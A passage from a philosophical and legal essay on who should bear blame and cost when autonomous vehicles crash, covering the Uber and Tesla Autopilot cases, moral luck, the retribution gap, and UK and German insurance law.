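The defamation argument does little to help Vasquez, because it applies only to false accusations. The state could say only true things about her and still mislead the public if it had nothing comparable to say about Uber. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of problem a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator with limited control can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. Vasquez fits this description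 only partly, because she could have prevented the death, although she had no say in how Uber designed the braking or staffed the car.

She also differs from the users in the paper because Uber had trained her and was paying her to watch a system it knew was unfinished. She therefore had a stronger duty than a private person would have in a finished car that drives more safely than most people.

### The Florida verdict

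A civil jury can divide responsibility between a driver and a company, as one did in August 2025 in a case about a Tesla using Autopilot. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it constantly, and the car was not an autonomous vehicle in the paper's sense.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts both sides agreed on before the trial. In April 2019, George McGee was driving in Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. He had pressed the accelerator and raised the speed to 62 mph, overriding the system's limit of 45. The car went through a junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two pedestrians, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

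McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet if he had been looking. At 62 mph that is about 11 seconds, far longer than Vasquez had. He also said he had understood before the crash that stopping for signs was his job.

But Tesla had plenty of warning about how he drove. In three months, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. After a strikeout he frequently pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed Autopilot. On the final trip he had already received one strikeout and five audible warnings. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. Tesla stated in its manual that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet he could use it on a two-lane country road.

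The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that Tesla had to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off unsuitable roads and done more to keep drivers attentive, and the verdict suggests the jury agreed.

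The second of these arguments is that if people predictably stop watching, a manufacturer that relies on them to watch has a worse design. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin treat this tendency only as an excuse for the user. In McGee's case it was a partial excuse at most, and the jury could hold Tesla responsible without clearing him.

In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Electrek reports that Tesla then appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. It also lists a July brief in which the Chamber and its allies asked the court to throw out the verdict.

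### How people divide blame between driver and car

Experiments suggest that people blame a machine less when a human has also made a mistake. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, described crashes that killed a pedestrian and asked people to rate how much each driver, human or machine, was to blame and had caused the death. In some of the crashes, a machine was driving toward the pedestrian and its supervisor failed to step in. The machine's average rating was 57 when the supervisor was human and 68 when the supervisor was another machine. In a second study, it was 60 with a human supervisor and 76 in a fully autonomous car.

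Participants blamed machines and humans about equally when only one driver made a mistake, by wrongly overriding the other and swerving into the pedestrian. The tendency to blame machines less also disappeared in a third study, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

It may be reasonable to blame the human more, since a person, unlike a car, can deserve moral criticism. Judging the same machine failure less severely because a person also failed is harder to justify, especially as participants were not dividing a fixed total of blame. The human in these stories could have prevented the death, so the result is not evidence that people blame users who had no chance to intervene. Participants also gave some blame to people in fully autonomous cars, who had no part in the driving, and that finding comes closer to showing this.

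Awad and colleagues feared that juries would let manufacturers off too lightly. The Florida jury put two-thirds of the responsibility on the driver, but it still penalized the manufacturer heavily, with $200 million in punitive damages.

People who might have to answer for such crashes themselves can also hold the human responsible. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, asked 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, about an ambulance that drives itself without the crew needing to touch the wheel or pedals. For a crash on a non-emergency journey, 21 held the crew primarily responsible, eight chose the driving system or its manufacturer, and five chose the fire department. The survey was small and covered only one station, and the answers may reflect a professional ethic of taking responsibility.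 Yamazoe and Yamaguchi also cite a study by Zhai and colleagues in which people held humans less responsible as automation increased, partly because the humans seemed to have less control.

### The British "user-in-charge"

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 largely removes the duty to intervene for cars that the government has authorised as self-driving. Under the Act, the "user-in-charge" is a person who could take control of such a car but is letting it drive. That person commits no offence through the way the car drives, so prosecutors cannot charge them with careless or dangerous driving if it runs a red light or kills a child. The company responsible for the authorised system answers to the regulator instead. The user-in-charge keeps other duties, such as having insurance and making sure children wear seat belts.

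The protection ends if the car asks the user to take over and the time allowed runs out. The request must leave enough time to take control, and the car must be able to cope safely if the user does not respond. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin see no problem with a duty to intervene when the car gives a timely warning, so the act keeps roughly the part of the duty that they can defend.

The act does not make this depend on whether watchful users would reduce accidents further. If they would save another 15% of lives, as in the paper's example, excusing them from watching means those lives are lost. The act tries to limit such deaths through its safety principles, which must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver.

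The government said in 2025 that it expected to bring the act fully into force in the second half of 2027. The act would not protect a driver in McGee's position, because his car needed constant supervision. Prosecutors could treat him like any other driver who looked away from the road. But the act does make it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

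## Sharing the cost among all users

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would make users pay when a self-driving car hits somebody, even if users have no legal duty to watch the road, because users knowingly take part in a risky practice. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin describe two ways of doing this.

In Scenario A, all users share the cost of all crashes, since they all take much the same risk. The tax or insurance premium they pay might depend partly on how far each car travels. In Scenario B, each user is personally responsible for the crashes of the car they are using.

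### The same average cost, divided differently

Suppose a country has a million autonomous vehicles, each travelling 15,000 kilometres a year, with one accident every 2 million kilometres, the rate Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin imagine. There would be 7,500 accidents a year. If the average accident cost €40,000 (an invented figure), the total would be €300 million. Under Scenario A, that is €300 per car each year, or 2 cents per kilometre. Under Scenario B, about one user in 133 would owe €40,000 and the others would owe nothing.

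Each user's expected cost is about the same in both scenarios, because a 1 in 133 chance of owing €40,000 averages out to about €300. But most people would rather pay €300 than risk a bill that could ruin them. Many users could not pay €40,000, so some victims would get nothing. These are good practical reasons to prefer Scenario A. They are also reasons for users in Scenario B to buy insurance, and if they all did, the cost would be spread much as in Scenario A. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's own argument against Scenario B is about blame.

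### Blame and bad luck

Scenario B resembles the way people already judge human drivers. Most drivers have gone a little too fast or looked away for a moment. People treat this as a small mistake if nobody dies and as a serious moral failing if somebody does, though the difference may be pure luck.

Moral luck is the idea that chance outcomes can change how much blame a person deserves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), it is a problem because people seem committed to judging one another only for what they can control, yet they blame a murderer more than someone whose shot missed because the intended victim happened to trip.

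Nagel, in *Moral Luck*, gives the example of a truck driver who runs over a child. If the driver is not at fault at all, he will feel terrible but has no reason to reproach himself. If he neglected to have his brakes checked, and this contributed to the child's death, he will blame himself for the death. If no child had appeared, he would have blamed himself only slightly for neglecting the brakes. So luck affects blame, but only if the driver has done something wrong.

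Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that no driver is ever entirely without fault. Careful driving lowers the risk to others but does not remove it, and they cite the philosopher Douglas Husak, who criticizes how casually people use cars, even when they don't need to. The user of an autonomous vehicle also knows that it might hit a child. If the slightest fault is enough for luck to matter, then luck must affect how much blame every car user deserves, however careful they are. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin call this conclusion "ludicrous" and say that even Nagel would not accept it. Conduct ranges by degrees from perfectly right to outrageously wrong, and they find it absurd that luck should not matter at all when conduct is perfect but matter a great deal when it is slightly worse. They therefore reject moral luck, and Scenario B with it.

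A defender of moral luck can avoid this sudden jump by letting luck magnify blame in proportion to fault. Nagel observes that, in cases of negligence, people's judgments seem to follow the degree of fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. Suppose a careful driver's fault is 1, a drunk driver's is 60, and causing a death multiplies blame by ten. The careful driver who kills someone then scores 10, while the drunk driver scores 60 for getting home safely and 600 for killing someone. This view is not obviously ludicrous, because although luck matters in every case, the careful driver who kills someone is still much less to blame than the drunk driver who gets home safely.

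Nagel is also a less committed defender of moral luck than Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin suggest. He thinks people cannot easily stop judging by results, but he is also drawn to the view that blame should depend on control, and he says there is no satisfactory solution.

Even so, proportional luck does little to support Scenario B. If using an autonomous vehicle is a tiny fault, a user whose car happens to crash is only slightly more to blame than other users, which would hardly justify making that user bear the whole cost.

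Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin could drop the claim that every user is slightly at fault, which also conflicts with what they say about Scenario A. If users who look after their cars and let them drive do nothing wrong, they are like Nagel's faultless truck driver, and they have no fault for luck to increase. Scenario B would then fail even if moral luck exists, but Scenario A would still hold because it does not depend on fault. This reasoning would not apply to users who neglect or tamper with their cars, and the paper's proposal for sharing costs covers only well-maintained, up-to-date cars that nobody has tampered with.

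### When people want someone punished

The main objection to Scenario A is that people may want more than money. Parents whose child has died may receive full compensation from an insurance pool and still want to see someone punished. Nyholm thinks many people would find a tax or mandatory insurance inadequate for this reason. He is applying an argument from Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*.

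Danaher starts from psychological evidence that when people are harmed, they look for a wrongdoer and want that person punished in proportion to their blame. They are seldom satisfied when only an organisation is punished. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, many people called for punishing individual bankers as well as fining their companies. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will look for someone to punish. This will leave a retribution gap, because the robot lacks the mental capacities to deserve punishment, and its makers will often have neither intended the harm nor recklessly ignored the danger. Any blame the makers do deserve may be slight and spread over a large team.

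Danaher thinks it is much easier to make sure victims are compensated, and suggests strict liability or social insurance. Scenario A could therefore pay every victim in full without narrowing the retribution gap. He worries that people will find scapegoats, or lose trust in the courts and take the law into their own hands. But he accepts that someone who believes in punishing people only because they deserve it should see no injustice here, since nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it.

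Nyholm thinks such gaps are rarer than Danaher suggests, because automated cars don't act independently of people. He describes driving in one as a collaboration in which a human is in charge of a robot. He compares it to a bank robbery in which an adult supervises a child who carries the gun and does most of the work. The adult is responsible because the robbery was the adult's idea and the adult could step in at any time. If a person supervises a car and can take over, that person is responsible for how it drives. If the company monitors its cars and updates them when it dislikes how they drive, the people who make and update them are mainly responsible.

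Nyholm would find out who is most responsible by asking who supervises the car, who can start or stop it, whose driving-style preferences it follows, who can best observe its behaviour and who understands how it works. He also considers who owns the car and what role each person has.

De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies that these questions may have different answers. One person may be able to stop the car, another to update its software, and a third may be best placed to monitor it. If a car crashes on the way to a grocery shop, the traveller chose the shop and the company's software set the route, but the two were not really working together. Several firms may also have written parts of the software. De Jong concludes that even when we know everyone involved, we may be unable to divide responsibility among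 them satisfactorily.

De Jong also worries that many small shares of blame may not add up to the right total. But there need not be a fixed amount of blame for each death. If ten people each made a trivial mistake, their total blame may be small even if the result is terrible.

The bank robbery comparison has another problem. The adult wants the robbery to happen, whereas the traveller wants groceries and the engineers want a safe journey. Being in charge of the car may mean that the traveller and engineers have to explain the crash or pay for it, but it does not show that they deserve punishment. Nyholm's account could therefore be right about who is responsible and still leave a retribution gap.

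Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, questions the desire for retribution itself. He relies on the philosopher Isaac Wiegman's argument that anger evolved because punishing people had useful effects, such as deterring them. If so, the feeling that someone must suffer is poor evidence that punishment is good apart from its effects. Kraaijeveld concludes that this feeling cannot justify punishment when there is nobody to blame, and that people have a responsibility to control it. They could practise a rule such as "if I cannot identify anyone to blame, I will think that retribution is not the right response".

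Kraaijeveld gives an example from Arizona, where people near Phoenix threw rocks at Waymo's self-driving vans and slashed their tyres after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. Waymo had nothing to do with her death. Kraaijeveld admits that nobody can be sure what motivated the attackers, but the attacks look like the scapegoating that Danaher feared.

The evolutionary argument is controversial, but the defense of Scenario A doesn't depend on it. Even people who trust their desire for retribution usually agree that it is wrong to punish the innocent. So although we can expect the retribution gap to make people angry about Scenario A, it is only a weak reason to think the scenario is unjust.

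Sharing the cost doesn't prevent the state from punishing people who do deserve it. According to *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, the act makes certain senior managers criminally liable for misleading the regulator when they seek approval for a car. After other crashes, a family could at least learn what happened from a public investigation like the one into Herzberg's death.

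### Should users also bear the physical danger?

Kauppinen argues in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* that users may have to accept more than a share of the cost. In his example, Jerry keeps his self-driving car well maintained and updated, but it goes out of control through freak circumstances. The car can either hit Janey, who is sunbathing in a park, or take Jerry into a ravine. Both options carry a high risk of death.

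Kauppinen thinks the car should usually put Jerry in danger. Jerry chose to travel in a way that he knew might endanger others, and he could have avoided it without unreasonable burden. Janey made no such choice. Jerry isn't blameworthy, but his choice makes him morally "liable", so the car would not wrong him by directing some of the danger at him. A human driver might be allowed to save his own life, but the programmer is not in danger and has no such excuse for favouring Jerry. Because Jerry has been careful, his liability is low, and Kauppinen suggests that the car might choose at random, with perhaps a four in five chance of endangering Jerry and one in five of endangering Janey.

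He presents this as a disagreement with Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, who in his view deny that users are responsible for the risk their cars pose. He argues that users are still liable even if bad luck means they are not to blame. But he overlooks Scenario A, in which users pay because they are responsible for a risk, although they are not to blame.

The real disagreement is about what users owe. An insurance pool can spread a €40,000 bill over a million people after a crash, but it can't divide a death among them. Kauppinen's rule spreads the danger beforehand. If ten such dilemmas arose each year among the million cars in the example above, about eight would endanger the user, so each user's yearly chance of being endangered would be about 8 in a million. Before a dilemma arises, the rule resembles Scenario A because everybody accepts the same small risk, but it looks much more like Scenario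 B once the car is heading for the ravine.

The rule also depends on who is in the car. A child sent to school in it by her parents has not made the kind of choice Kauppinen requires, and a blind person might have no other reasonable way to travel. To apply the rule fairly, the car would need this information about its passengers, or its programmers would have to ignore these differences. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin say only, in a footnote, that some programmed reactions might use certain groups as a means to an end.

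### Robotaxis and human drivers

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin write about the "owners/users" of autonomous vehicles as if they were the same people. But in a robotaxi, or driverless taxi, the user is a passenger who chooses the destination, and sometimes there is no passenger, while the owner is a company that maintains the car and decides when to take it off the road.

The answer to most of Nyholm's questions here is the company, so de Jong's problem is less serious than it would be for a private car. It also makes sense for the company to pay into the pool, with passengers contributing through their fares. At 2 cents per kilometre, a ten-kilometre ride would include 20 cents for crashes, which seems a fair price for taking part in the practice. A company with 100,000 such cars would expect about 750 accidents a year and could nearly act as its own pool. Making a passenger pay for the crash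 of the car they were in would be the least plausible version of Scenario B, since they did not even choose the car.

Human drivers also take part in a practice that endangers others, but there are reasons not to make them pay into the same pool. The pool covers crashes that autonomous vehicles cause, and people who don't use these cars don't create that risk. Sharing the cost of all crashes would also make people with safer cars subsidise the others. At the German rate of one accident every 1.46 million kilometres, crashes among a million human-driven cars would cost about €411 per car on the assumptions used above. A common pool would charge everyone about €355. Users of autonomous vehicles would then pay €55 more than their own cars' crashes cost, and drivers would have less reason to switch.

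If autonomous vehicles make the roads safer, pedestrians benefit as well as drivers, but it would be strange to charge pedestrians for the risk of being run over.

### Insurance in Britain and Germany

Britain already has a law close to Scenario A. Goudkamp explains in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* that, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must compensate anyone injured when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps this arrangement.

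The user can also claim, unless the accident was entirely due to their negligence in letting the car drive itself when this was inappropriate. Insurers may limit their liability if an insured person makes prohibited software changes or unreasonably fails to install safety-critical updates. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin similarly exclude neglected cars from their proposal.

Goudkamp objects that the act treats victims differently because of luck. A pedestrian hit by an ordinary car must usually prove that somebody was at fault, while one hit by an automated vehicle need not, although neither chose which car it would be. He also points out that the act does not help the victim if the car still needed a human to monitor it, because such a car was not legally "driving itself". If a defect caused the crash and even an attentive driver could not have prevented it, the driver was not at fault either.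 Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin want to protect such users from false blame, but that does not help the victim, who would have to sue the manufacturer.

German law avoids much of this difference between victims. Under the Road Traffic Act, a vehicle's keeper, usually the person or company that runs it at their own expense, is liable for injuries its operation causes, even without fault. This liability is capped and doesn't apply if the cause was force majeure. The rule covers both ordinary and self-driving cars, and keepers must normally have insurance. This formally resembles Scenario B, because liability falls on the keeper of one particular car, but insurance spreads the cost as in Scenario A. The keeper of a robotaxi would normally be the company that runs it, so the passenger would not be liable merely for riding in it.

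However, insurance can partly recreate Scenario B. If an insurer raises one user's premium after a crash that no user could have prevented, that user pays for bad luck. To follow Scenario A, insurers would have to base premiums on factors that affect the risk, such as distance travelled and the model of car.

### Keeping pressure on manufacturers

Charging by model would also help maintain manufacturers' incentive to prevent crashes, which may weaken if users pay for them. Suppose half the cars in the example had one accident every 2 million kilometres and the other half had one every 4 million. The less safe cars would cost €300 a year each and the safer ones €150. Under a flat charge of €225, someone who bought a safer car would save nothing. If insurers charged by model, that buyer would save €150 a year, and the manufacturer could use this to sell the car. Charging by model also fits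 the reasoning behind Scenario A, since users should pay equal shares only if they impose similar risks.

The British scheme puts more direct pressure on the company behind the driving system, because insurers can try to recover their payouts from it. Another law firm's guide, CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, says this company will usually be the manufacturer or developer. But Goudkamp notes that product liability claims in the UK are expensive and seldom succeed. When insurers recover nothing, policyholders bear the cost, even if a foreign company was responsible. An insurer that has paid for many similar crashes should at least have more money and evidence for such a claim than a single injured pedestrian.

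If insurers recovered all their payouts from manufacturers, manufacturers would again bear the full liability that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin feared would stop them from developing the cars. They would probably add the expected cost to the price of each car, so users would pay for much of it anyway. Charging manufacturers rather than users therefore has less effect on who finally pays than on who has a reason to make the cars safer and whether a company can survive an unexpectedly large number of claims.
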